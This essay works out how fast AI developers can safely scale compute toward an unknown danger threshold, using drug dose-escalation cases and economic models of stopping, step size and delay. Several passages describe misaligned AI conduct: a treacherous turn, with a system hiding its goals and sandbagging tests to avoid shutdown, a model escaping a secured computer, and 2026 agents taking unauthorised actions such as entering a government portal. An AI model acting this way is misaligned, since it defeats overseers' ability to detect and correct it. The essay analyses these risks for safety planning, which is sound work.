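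Even without a true discontinuity, the slope limit is hard to set. *Transductive Active Learning* notes that the worst-case limit is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from expanding. If the developer in the example had to allow for a slope of 1 per doubling instead of 0.1, a room of 0.3 would permit only 0.3 doublings, or 23% more effective compute. The developer may then be tempted to take a gentler slope from past results. Some versions of SafeOpt drop the explicit limit and rely on the statistical model alone, but this often still assumes smoothness, because many of the usual models treat very steep functions as unlikely.

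The developer has some choice over what to measure, and this can matter more than the choice of L. In the earlier example of a model breaking out of a secured computer, suppose the model must get through ten stages. If it succeeds at each stage 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 3% of its attempts. At 90% per stage it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A developer that records only complete break-outs will see very few until the model already passes each stage most of the time. Scoring each stage separately gives the developer a smoother measure, to which the slope rule may apply.

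### Raising the dose in drug trials

Researchers testing a new drug in people for the first time face a similar problem, because they must raise the dose towards an unknown toxic level. A traditional schedule in cancer trials increases the dose by 100%, then by 67%, 50% and 40%, and after that by about 33% each time. Measured in doublings, the steps shrink from 1 to about 0.4. The researchers fix these increments in advance, so patients' reactions affect only the decision to stop.

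In a later method, escalation with overdose control, researchers keep a probability distribution for the highest dose that patients can tolerate and update it as results come in. They give the next patient the highest dose whose chance of exceeding that level stays within a cap, often 25%. If our developer at level 2 applied a 25% cap, and the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between there and level 10, it would take steps of 2, 1.5 and then 1.1 doublings. The steps shrink even without warning signs, because each doubling completed safely raises the chance that the next one will cross the threshold. But the three steps together carry a 58% chance of crossing it.

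Trial researchers can accept such a cap because a dose slightly above the tolerable level typically causes treatable side effects, and because milder reactions at lower doses warn them beforehand. An AI developer facing an irreversible catastrophe would also need a cap on the total risk.

In March 2006, a trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London tested TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer hoped to use it against autoimmune disease and certain cancers. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) gives the planned doses as 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, with at least 14 days of observation before each increase. The planned increases shrank from fivefold to fourfold to 2.5-fold, but the volunteers who received the drug became critically ill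 after the first dose, before any increase.

The starting dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that monkeys had tolerated, or about nine doublings below it. Attarwala (2010) explains in *TGN1412* that the calculation relied on monkeys reacting to the drug as people would, and that a subtle difference in the molecule it binds to may be why they didn't. The whole safety margin was calculated from the monkey test, so it was unreliable however wide it looked. The monkeys' blood had also shown a moderate rise in cytokines, the signalling molecules that flooded the volunteers' bodies. Attarwala lists this rise among the signs that should have prompted more caution.

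The short gaps between infusions made matters worse. Staff infused eight volunteers ten minutes apart, six receiving the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that five of the six given the drug developed severe headaches after a median of 60 minutes. All six were critically ill within 16 hours, though all survived. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when staff infused the last. Since all six had muscle pain within 95 minutes, a two-hour wait after the first person received the drug could have spared the other five. An outside laboratory analysed the blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions, so those results were not available as the emergency developed.

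The Royal Statistical Society concluded that treating volunteers simultaneously is inappropriate in a genuine first-in-human trial. It asked researchers to leave a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge. Researchers should also justify that interval and the dose steps in advance, and state how long laboratory results will take. An official panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, gave similar advice. According to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, the panel wanted one person to receive the first dose in trials of this kind, with enough time for reactions to develop before anyone else received it. The European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) covers criteria for stopping a trial and rules for moving to the next dose. But the problem has persisted, and when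 Grieve and Senn examined a later set of trials, of the drug BIA 10-2474, they again singled out the dosing interval and the stopping rules.

Staggered doses help only if the harm shows quickly. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. An early study of 43 patients over two to four weeks showed no sign of liver damage on first examination. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients then developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. Smaller dose increases would not have warned the researchers in time if the damage took months to appear.

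The nearest AI equivalent of dosing one volunteer first is to release a new model to a few users before the rest. This limits the harm users can do with it, but does not protect against a model that escapes the developer's control before release.

### Do dangerous AI properties come with a warning band?

Shah and colleagues make the most detailed case for approximate continuity, the assumption that AI capabilities will grow without large, sudden jumps. They give several reasons for it. When thousands of people are working on many separate subproblems, a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. A search through the history of technology found several leaps worth more than a century of progress at earlier rates, but too few to make one likely in AI.

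One study predicted combined scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. Another predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using one-twentieth of the compute the model needed. If a forecast can be off by 20 points over a tenfold step, a developer whose safety score is only 15 points from the limit shouldn't rely on that forecast to justify the step.

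Narrow skills are less predictable. Researchers have reported many tasks on which performance barely changed with scale and then rose abruptly, but for most the rise was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues looked for models that went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and found only a few. The two cases they describe are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task its designers chose because it was adversarial to language models. Both jumps followed an increase in training compute of roughly tenfold or more.

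So on those two tasks, any warning band was probably narrower than the 3.3 doublings in a tenfold step, but we can't tell how much narrower without testing models in between. The paper concludes that very large jumps are rare "particularly when measurements are taken at relatively close increments" of compute. DeepMind's evidence for continuity therefore also supports taking small steps, and it is much less reassuring for a developer that takes large ones.

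Some of the reported jumps may come from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, smooth progress on the parts of a task can look like a sudden leap, as with the ten-stage break-out. Shah and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the all-or-nothing result is often what matters in practice, and researchers may identify the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. They allow for sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general, and they say that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins.

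Another weakness is that many of these studies vary a model's scale while keeping the prompts and tools around it fixed. Better tools or further training can add capability with little extra compute, so a developer may take a larger step than one would expect from its training budget. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this too.

The main counterargument is that a system might behave well to hide the warning signs. Suppose a system has goals that its developer would reject, and understands that the developer would retrain it or shut it down after discovering them. While the system is too weak to act on those goals successfully, its best plan is to pass every test. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it acts, so its visible behaviour changes suddenly even if its abilities have grown smoothly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn in 2014. No number of behavioural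 tests would help, because the system has the same reason to pass all of them. It might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which would make its capability scores too low.

The argument works, but only for a system that has such goals, hides them consistently and judges correctly when it is strong enough. Anthropic's observation about Claude Sonnet 4.5 bears on only part of this argument. It shows that a model can suspect it is being tested, which makes the test weaker evidence. But the model wrote its suspicion where researchers could read it, so it was not hiding that it had noticed.

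The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shah and colleagues' claim about continuity concerns general capabilities. They count a system as misaligned if it knowingly gives wrong answers that hold up under human scrutiny, and they plan for such a system with monitoring and restricted access, which should limit the harm even if training has failed. For misuse dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the model usually has no reason to hide what it can do. A warning band is then fairly likely, and closely spaced tests should find it if the developer elicits the model's abilities well. Benchmark results are much weaker evidence when the danger is that the system deceives its developer.

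Small steps might still help there. Between systems too weak to deceive anybody and systems that deceive reliably, there may be a range in which systems try to deceive the developer and get caught. This range would also be a warning band, and shorter steps would make the developer more likely to land in it. The range would be narrower if a system were cautious enough to wait until it could deceive well. The developer could also narrow it by training away each deception it caught and moving on, since the deceptions that survived would be the ones it couldn't catch. Shah and colleagues warn for a similar reason that training a model against its monitor could hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. A developer that catches a system deceiving its tests should therefore treat this as the alarm and stop scaling, even if further training makes the deception disappear.

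## How should progress be traded against overshoot?

A developer that gets no warning before it crosses the danger threshold may still discover the crossing when it tests its newest system. Smaller steps limit the overshoot, though they don't make the crossing less likely. They also require the developer to stop and test more often, which is worthwhile if a larger overshoot does more harm.

### The square-root rule

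Suppose a developer advances d doublings at a time and always notices a crossing at the next test. The threshold could be anywhere within the step that crosses it, so the overshoot is at most d and on average d/2.

The following derivation is an illustration with invented figures. Let c be the cost of one stop, in weeks of lost progress. Let h be the hazard per doubling, and k the harm per doubling of overshoot, also in weeks of progress. The developer makes 1/d stops per doubling, which cost c/d. It has a chance h per doubling of crossing the threshold, and the average overshoot then does harm worth kd/2. The total cost per doubling is

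c/d + hkd/2

Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best step:

d = √(2c / (hk))

With a hazard of 5% and a harm of 40 weeks, a developer whose stops each take one week should advance one doubling at a time. For each doubling, it loses one week to stops and, on average, another week to overshoot. If each stop takes four weeks, the best step is two doublings, or a fourfold increase. AI companies have written similar multiples into their policies, but the resemblance comes from the figures chosen here, so it isn't evidence for those policies.

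Forty weeks is a low estimate of the harm from a catastrophe. If a doubling of overshoot did 4,000 weeks' worth of harm (about 77 years), the best step with one-week stops would be a tenth of a doubling, or about 7% more effective compute. Even with steps that small, the stops and the expected harm would add up to 20 weeks per doubling. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a doubling represents only about 16 weeks of progress, so the developer would do better not to advance at all.

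### When to change the step

Because of the square root, the best step changes proportionally less than the quantities it depends on, so a fourfold rise in hazard only halves the step. If the length of a stop and the harm from overshoot don't change, a fixed interval between tests is best only when the hazard is also constant. The next table applies the rule to the three invented priors used earlier, with one-week stops and a harm of 40 weeks per doubling.

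| Prior over the threshold | Best step from level 8 | Best step from level 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Even over levels 0 to 20 | 0.77 doublings (1.7-fold) | 0.55 doublings (1.5-fold) |
| Constant hazard of 5% per doubling | 1 doubling (twofold) | 1 doubling (twofold) |
| Even odds that no threshold exists; otherwise a constant hazard of 10% per doubling | 1.3 doublings (2.4-fold) | 1.6 doublings (threefold) |

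The choice of step size is less sensitive to the prior than the choice of where to stop. The best steps from level 14 differ only by a factor of three across the priors, whereas the best stopping points for the same priors ranged from level 10 to never stopping. Whether steps should shrink or grow as the developer advances still depends on the prior.

Faster tests justify smaller steps. If a developer automates its tests and cuts the delay at each stop from four weeks to one, it should halve its step from two doublings to one. The combined loss from stops and overshoot then falls from four weeks per doubling to two. If the developer keeps taking steps of two doublings, the loss falls only to 2.5 weeks per doubling, most of it from overshoot.

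Smaller steps are also better when tests are unreliable, because the developer may cross the threshold and take another step before noticing. If each test has an independent 70% chance of detecting a crossing, the average overshoot rises from half a step to 0.93 of a step, and the overshoot can exceed a full step. The best step size falls by about a quarter.

Harm may also grow faster than in proportion to overshoot. If it grows with the square of overshoot, the average harm from a crossing is kd²/3, and the best step is the cube root of 3c/(2hk). With the same figures, the best step is 0.91 doublings for a one-week stop and 1.44 for a four-week stop. Longer stops are then a weaker reason to take longer steps, since quadrupling the length of a stop increases the best step by only 59%, rather than doubling it as it does when harm is proportional to overshoot.

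### Gradual search or a single push

All of these results require harm to grow with overshoot. If every crossing does the same harm K, the total cost per doubling is c/d + hK. The second term no longer depends on the step, so the developer should stop as rarely as possible, which is Diekert's single step again. If part of the harm is fixed and part grows with overshoot, the fixed part affects whether to advance but not the best step.

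Economists have found both patterns in problems unrelated to catastrophe. *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (Rob, 1991) studies entry into a new market of unknown size. In an earlier version, *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market under Uncertainty* (1988), the product sells at a fixed price until total capacity exceeds demand, and then the price drops to zero permanently. Investors can't recover what they spent on capacity, so the money wasted is proportional to the excess capacity. After each round of building, everyone can see whether the price has dropped.

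Rob's planner should expand over several rounds. If the hazard of reaching the market's limit is constant, each round adds the same amount. If the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, each round adds the same fraction of the remaining range. Suppose the market could be any size up to 100 units, income next period counts 90% as much as income now, and a unit of capacity costs five periods' sales. The planner following Rob's formula then builds 24 units, then 18, then 14, for as long as the price holds. These additions shrink faster than the square-root rule would suggest, because less is lost by waiting when fewer customers are left to serve.

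*Dynamic Quotas with Learning* (Karp and Costello, 2000) finds the opposite for a regulator who limits a firm's pollution without knowing what it costs the firm to cut emissions. The firm's emissions reveal its costs if the quota is higher than the firm needs, but under a tighter quota the regulator learns only that the firm wanted to emit more. Raising the quota beyond what the firm would emit anyway does no extra damage, because the firm's emissions stay the same.

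This regulator should experiment at most once, in the first period, whatever the result. In one of the paper's examples, the firm's preferred emissions lie between 14 and 25 units. A regulator who ignored the chance to learn would set the quota at 13.9 and learn nothing. The best quota is 17.1, which has a 28% chance of revealing the firm's costs. *Dynamic Taxes and Quotas with Learning* (Karp, 2004) keeps this result and compares the quota with a tax, which reveals the firm's costs in one period.

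Diekert attributes the difference to the loss from going too far. The two problems also differ in how much must be lost to learn anything. Rob's planner can learn a little at a small loss by building slightly more, while any quota loose enough to reveal something causes a substantial loss at once. Diekert leaves open whether a single search is best only when both features are present. The comparison is good evidence that harmful overshoot favours gradual search, but it doesn't prove that harmless overshoot always favours a single push.

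### Which AI harms grow with overshoot?

Misuse often looks like Rob's market. Suppose that models past a certain level give criminals real help in attacking computer networks. A model slightly past that level might make a few skilled attackers somewhat faster, while one three doublings past it might allow thousands of unskilled people to attempt attacks. When the developer finds out, it can strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. These measures won't undo past attacks, but they should prevent many later ones.

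Economic models in which harm is reversible also allow for repeated experiments. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a manager who repeatedly chooses a pollution level and can pay to repair the damage after crossing an unknown threshold. *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives* (Wong, 2025) considers someone who learns the value of each new option only by trying it, but can always return to the best one so far. If the cost of exploring rises more than proportionally with speed, this person should advance continuously and never jump ahead. A developer that can return to its previous model has similar protection.

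Being able to withdraw a model provides only limited insurance against overshoot. A developer can't recall a model once its weights, the numbers needed to run it, are public or stolen. A single biological attack could cause a pandemic before the developer reacts. Knowledge also outlasts a withdrawn model. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats research itself as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

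Loss of control is harder to classify. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, a definition that excludes mild cases. But the size of the overshoot could affect whether such a loss happens. A system barely able to break out of a secured computer might be poor at hiding or at obtaining money and computing power, and its developer might manage to shut it down. A system four doublings stronger might have none of these weaknesses.

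Suppose, as an illustration, that the developer can contain any system up to m doublings beyond the threshold, and that a stronger one causes harm K. A step no longer than m is then safe from the worst outcome. If a longer step crosses the threshold, it goes beyond the limit with probability 1 − m/d, so the total cost per doubling is

c/d + hK(1 − m/d)

The best step is m if a stop takes less than hKm weeks. Otherwise, it is as long as possible. With a hazard h of 5%, a harm K of 4,000 weeks and a limit m of half a doubling, the developer should take half-doubling steps unless each stop takes more than 100 weeks.

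With perfect tests, the largest safe step is the width of the warning band below the threshold plus the containment limit, which is how far above the threshold a system can be and still be contained. If the band is one doubling and the limit is half a doubling, steps of up to 1.5 doublings are safe. But the developer can't measure the containment limit directly without crossing the threshold. If a system can cause irreversible harm during training or before the next test, the limit may be zero, and limiting overshoot is then no reason to take small steps.

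### When the hazard and the harm are guesses

Nobody has measured h or k for a catastrophic property, and the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large in either one changes the best step by a factor of about 3.2. If the rule gives one doubling, the best step could then be anything from a 1.2-fold to a ninefold increase in effective compute. If both estimates are ten times too low, the best step is a tenth of a doubling. A company therefore can't use the rule to decide whether to test after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase.

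Its comparisons are more reliable. A developer that doubles its estimate of the hazard should shorten its steps by 29%, whatever the original estimate. A developer whose testing costs fall by three quarters should halve its steps, whatever the values of h and k. Outsiders can check the second case fairly easily, because the cost of a stop is much easier to observe than the danger.

Choosing the step size from a hazard estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten also raises the total loss only 74% above the minimum, whether the estimate is too high or too low. But underestimating the hazard wastes many more weeks than overestimating it. Suppose the developer takes steps of one doubling because it thinks hk is 2 weeks. If hk is really 20 weeks, it loses 11 weeks per doubling instead of the minimum of 6.3. If hk is really 0.2 weeks, it loses 1.1 weeks per doubling instead of 0.6.

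This asymmetry is a reason to take smaller steps under uncertainty. If 0.2, 2 and 20 are equally likely, the developer should use their average, 7.4, and take steps of about half a doubling. Using the middle value, 2, would double the step. The average depends mostly on the worst case, so the developer should put more effort into finding out whether 20 is plausible than into refining its central estimate.

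The productivity of safety research is also unmeasured, so Gan requires a rule to work at every productivity the regulator can't rule out. A developer could similarly choose the step that suits the highest hk it can't rule out. If that is 20, the step is 0.32 doublings, and the expected loss is at most 6.3 weeks per doubling. The developer would still have to justify its upper bound on hk.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator that doesn't know what a developer will learn about the dangers of its technology, or how fast. The rule with the best worst-case result, across all the ways the developer might learn, is a fixed fee and a hard quota on research, with no extra charge below the quota. The quota protects the regulator from a developer that becomes slightly more confident with each month without a disaster, and so always wants to go a little further. The regulator may move the quota only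 when its own beliefs about safety change. Even with a hard quota, it has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful.

### What progress is worth

k depends on both the expected damage and how much people value progress, so even an exact forecast of the damage wouldn't determine it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines this with a simple model in which advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show what the answer depends on.

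In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a person's yearly consumption. If another year of AI carries a 1% risk, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The year also raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth having. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should stop at once. This calculation applies the earlier stopping rule, with well-being as the benefit.

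The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra income. How fast it rises depends on their risk aversion. Suppose a 1% increase in income is worth the same to a person at any level of wealth, which economists call log utility. If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should then run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make consumption 55 times larger. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of log utility's 1, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

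Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for various benefits. The first row is almost log utility.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At the higher levels of risk aversion, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because consumption can raise well-being only so far. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because life extension and extinction both change people's chance of staying alive.

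Jones's figures can also be converted into weeks of progress, the unit used in the square-root rule. If a year of AI progress is worth 10% of consumption and extinction is as bad as losing six times consumption, then extinction is as bad as losing 60 years of progress, or about 3,100 weeks. A harm of 40 weeks per doubling of overshoot then corresponds to a 1.3% chance of extinction per doubling. If that chance were 10% instead, the best step with one-week stops and a 5% hazard would fall from one doubling (a 2-fold increase) to 0.36 of a doubling (a 1.3-fold increase).

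The best step size also depends on wealth. If AI doubled consumption, extinction would be as bad as losing 67 years of progress under log utility, or 130 years with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. The developer should then shorten its steps by 5% in the first case and 32% in the second, even if nothing about the technology had changed.

Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until safety work has reduced the risk. The model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the first much worse, and weighting it that way would raise k and make the best step even smaller.

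## How long should a developer wait between steps?

The square-root rule assumes that a developer will learn at its next test that it has crossed the threshold. If the harm takes months to appear, the developer may have taken several more steps by then. Its overshoot therefore depends on how often it takes steps as well as on how large they are.

As an illustration, suppose a crossing comes to light after a random delay that averages m months and is as likely to end in one month as in the next. A developer that takes steps of d doublings and waits w months after each one then overshoots on average by

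d/2 + d / (e^(w/m) − 1)

The first term is the overshoot from the step that crosses the threshold, and the second is the further overshoot from steps the developer takes before learning it has crossed. The first four schedules below all average one doubling every three months.

| Schedule | Average overshoot, three-month delay | Average overshoot, twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteenfold once a year | 2.07 doublings | 4.33 doublings |
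| Fourfold every six months | 1.31 | 4.08 |
| Twofold every three months | 1.08 | 4.02 |
| 1.2-fold every three weeks | 1.01 | 4.00 |
| Twofold once a year | 0.52 | 1.08 |

At a given speed, the average overshoot can't fall below the distance the developer covers during an average delay. With a three-month delay, going from sixteenfold to twofold steps halves the overshoot, but even smaller steps reduce it by almost nothing further. With a twelve-month delay, step size hardly matters, and the developer has to slow down to reduce the overshoot. Waiting longer between steps doesn't help if the developer takes larger steps to keep the same speed.

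A slower pace may also provide information about the next level, or allow time for research that makes the next system safer. But it keeps the current system in use for longer, which can itself be dangerous.

### What a clean record proves when harm is slow

In Liski and Salanié's model, the catastrophe follows a crossing after a random delay, and the planner sees only the catastrophe. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that some earlier step has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far. With S(x) as before, for the highest level tried, and p as the chance, judged before the first step, that no catastrophe would have occurred by now, the legacy is

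1 − S(x)/p

Without a delay, p equals S(x) and the legacy is zero. A delay makes p larger than S(x), because p then includes the cases in which the catastrophe has been triggered but has not happened yet.

The next table gives an example in which a developer has taken one step that had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and nothing has happened since. It shows the remaining chance that the step crossed the threshold.

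| Months since the step | Average delay of 3 months | Average delay of 12 months | Either average, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 24 | Under 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Two developers at the same level with the same clean record can therefore face very different risks. If the average delay is three months, a developer that took its step a year ago faces almost no remaining risk from it, while one that took the same step last month has learned very little. To reduce the chance that the step crossed the threshold from 10% to 1%, a developer has to wait 2.4 times the average delay. That is 7.2 months if the average is three months, but the wait rises to 20.5 months if the average is equally likely to be three or twelve months.

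What a planner should do during the wait depends on whether it can still limit the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the level where the planner would stop if it knew it had triggered nothing so far with the level it would aim for if it knew a catastrophe was coming.

The second level is higher when retreating does little to reduce the damage. For this case, Liski and Salanié's first theorem shows that the planner should keep advancing until it stops for good somewhere between the two levels. It should stop later if the legacy is larger at that point. In their simulated epidemic, the planner would stop at an infection level of 50 if it knew that it had not triggered a collapse of the health system, and would aim for 110 if it knew that a collapse was coming. In what they call fatalism, the planner lets infections rise closer to 110 the more likely a collapse already is, because it wants the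 economic benefits while they last.

Their second theorem covers the opposite case, in which damage depends strongly on the level at the time of the catastrophe. A planner with a large legacy should retreat and wait. If no catastrophe occurs, it becomes more confident and advances again. A planner that had already gone too far returns to its old peak and stays there, while one that had stopped short of the best level goes on to reach it. An optimal plan can therefore include a long pause followed by further progress, which never happens in Diekert's single-step model.

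The second theorem fits dangers that an AI developer can reduce by withdrawing its newest model. The developer would withdraw the model, wait to see whether harm appears, and then bring it back. If the catastrophe is equally bad at every level, as extinction would be, the first theorem applies, and by waiting the developer would learn only whether it was already too late to prevent the catastrophe.

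I am still wary of applying the fatalistic result to AI. The planner in the model can soften a pending catastrophe only by lowering the level, whereas a developer could search for the harm and try to stop it. The model also assumes that the average delay is known and doesn't depend on how far the planner goes. And a developer that wants to go faster could use the result as an excuse just by claiming that the damage is probably done.

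Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a harsher case. Crossing an unseen tipping point raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to a fixed level, nothing can lower that rate again, and a catastrophe ends all benefits. Beliefs about whether the tipping point has already been crossed change as in Liski and Salanié's model, but the decision-maker cannot limit the damage. It also benefits only while it is advancing, so it slows down but never stops. Eventually it passes every place where the tipping point could have been, and from then on it goes at full speed because slowing down can no longer prevent a crossing.

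In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker is initially 90% sure that it has already passed the tipping point. If it hasn't, the tipping point is 10 units ahead. Its best speed would be 2 units per period if it ignored the future. It starts at 1.85, whereas one who knew that the tipping point was still ahead would start at 0.59. Each period without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead and that a catastrophe can be avoided, so the decision-maker slows down. After about five periods, the chance that it has already crossed has fallen to 6%, and it is moving more slowly than the one who knew from the start.

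The result depends on the assumption that benefits end when progress does. A developer that stops scaling can still sell access to its existing AI models, so it loses less by stopping than the decision-maker in this model does.

### How late did developers find out in 2026?

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June, a lag of one to three months. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models that went back to April, up to four months earlier, although it may have known about them for some time.

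Both cases show that an AI system can take a serious unauthorised action without its developer noticing for months. A developer that doubled its effective compute every three months could have taken another step in that time. Neither case was a catastrophe or proof that a developer had crossed a danger threshold.

These lags are probably shorter than average, because people looking for incidents in the summer of 2026 could count only those that someone had already found. A breach that happened in April but stayed hidden until December would be missing from their list, along with its eight-month lag.

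A wait of four months would have covered both known cases, but two cases are a weak basis for choosing an interval. If the average lag before discovery is three months and lags vary as in the illustration, 26% last longer than four months and 9% last longer than 7.2 months.

Developers can also shorten the lag. If a company searched its agents' activity logs often enough to cut the average lag from three months to two weeks, the wait needed to bring a 10% suspicion down to 1% would fall from 7.2 months to about five weeks. This works only for harm that has already left a trace. More frequent checks in the first weeks might not have found the slow liver damage that fialuridine caused.

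### What waiting can teach

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a new technology: learning by doing, which comes from scaling it up, and learning by waiting, which comes from time passing at a given scale. In the model, scaling up is risky because no one can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. A side effect may become visible only after the technology has been at a large scale for long enough, so neither a long wait at a small scale nor a short time at a large one would reveal it.

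An invented example shows why waiting helps only up to a point. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings 10 units of benefit a year for the rest of a ten-year period. If it is dangerous, using it does 400 units of harm. Each year of study before release has a 50% chance of exposing the danger if there is one. Releasing the system at once has an expected value of 50 units. Waiting one year raises this to 61 and waiting two years to 62, but waiting three years lowers it to 58. If a year of study had less than a 22.5% chance of exposing the danger, waiting even one year would lower the expected value.

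In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator oversees a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator about the technology. The firm gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so it is too willing to take risks. The regulator can set fees, subsidies or hard limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo study an "adaptive speed limit", which caps the level the firm may reach in each period. The regulator sets each cap using what it has learned so far from scaling and waiting. The cap never falls, and the firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap.

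Their first theorem shows that the right speed limit gives the best possible worst case across everything the firm might learn and however eager it might be. That limit is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than this path. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower, society is at least as well off, because the firm is more eager than society and still decided to hold back.

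The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst case. Time consistency matters for AI because a regulator under pressure from industry will often want to revise its rules, and a firm that expects a revision may change its behaviour to influence it.

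These results assume a regulator that knows how likely the technology is to be harmful, what it would learn from each combination of level and time, and how much society would gain or lose. The regulator must also observe the firm's level and be able to enforce a hard cap. The model has only one firm and no danger threshold, because a bad technology does more harm the further the firm scales it. Koh and Sanguanmoo give no figure for the limit and leave the choice to democratic debate.

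A cap on the level at each date also doesn't always limit the size of a step. If the caps for three successive periods are 8, 9 and 10, a firm that has stayed at 8 may advance by two doublings in the third period. Such a jump is less dangerous in the model than it sounds, because the firm learns continuously as it scales and can stop partway. A developer that tests only its finished AI models would make the same jump without learning anything on the way, so it would need a separate limit on step size.

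Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from further scaling and more powerful systems caused no significant harm. Their point about learning by doing is fair, but if harm can take years to appear, its absence so far is weaker evidence that those steps were safe.

### When slowing down adds danger

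Slowing down can also increase the total danger. If hazards are constant, the cumulative hazard of a stretch of development is

state hazard per month × months + step hazard per doubling × doublings

A slower developer takes more months to cover the same number of doublings. Gan points out that this leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, unless growing safety knowledge reduces both.

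Suppose the state hazard is 1% a month, the step hazard is 5% per doubling, and a developer plans four doublings. If the developer takes one year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, and the chance of catastrophe is 27%. If the developer takes two years, the cumulative hazard is 0.44 and the chance is 36%. If the developer instead pauses for a year and then makes the four doublings in one year, the pause adds 0.12. To offset this, safety research during the pause has to remove at least 37.5% of the later hazard of 0.32. If it removes half, the chance of catastrophe is 24%.

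Gan applies the same reasoning to the period in which AI takes over AI research. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 40%. The calculation has three steps:

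1. Safety research during the pause reduces all later hazard to 35.6% of what it would have been, so 1.386 becomes 0.493.
2. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the first system stays in use for another year.
3. The total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%.

The 75% and the 40% are inputs that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not findings. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce the 40%. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the 40% is the chance of takeover under a system of independent risk assessment, not after a pause. The group offers both numbers as examples and calls itself highly uncertain. Gan also cites much lower estimates, including surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%.

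The scenario is more useful for showing when a pause pays. A short pause lowers the total danger if

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > state hazard of the current system

At the start of Gan's scenario, the left-hand side is 0.119 and the right-hand side is only 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. Near the end, from month 15.9, a pause with the usual research effort increases the risk, because little hazard lies ahead and the current system is itself very dangerous. Just before the end, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so keeping the current system running for another month would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe. A developer that stops scaling that late would also need to shut the system down.

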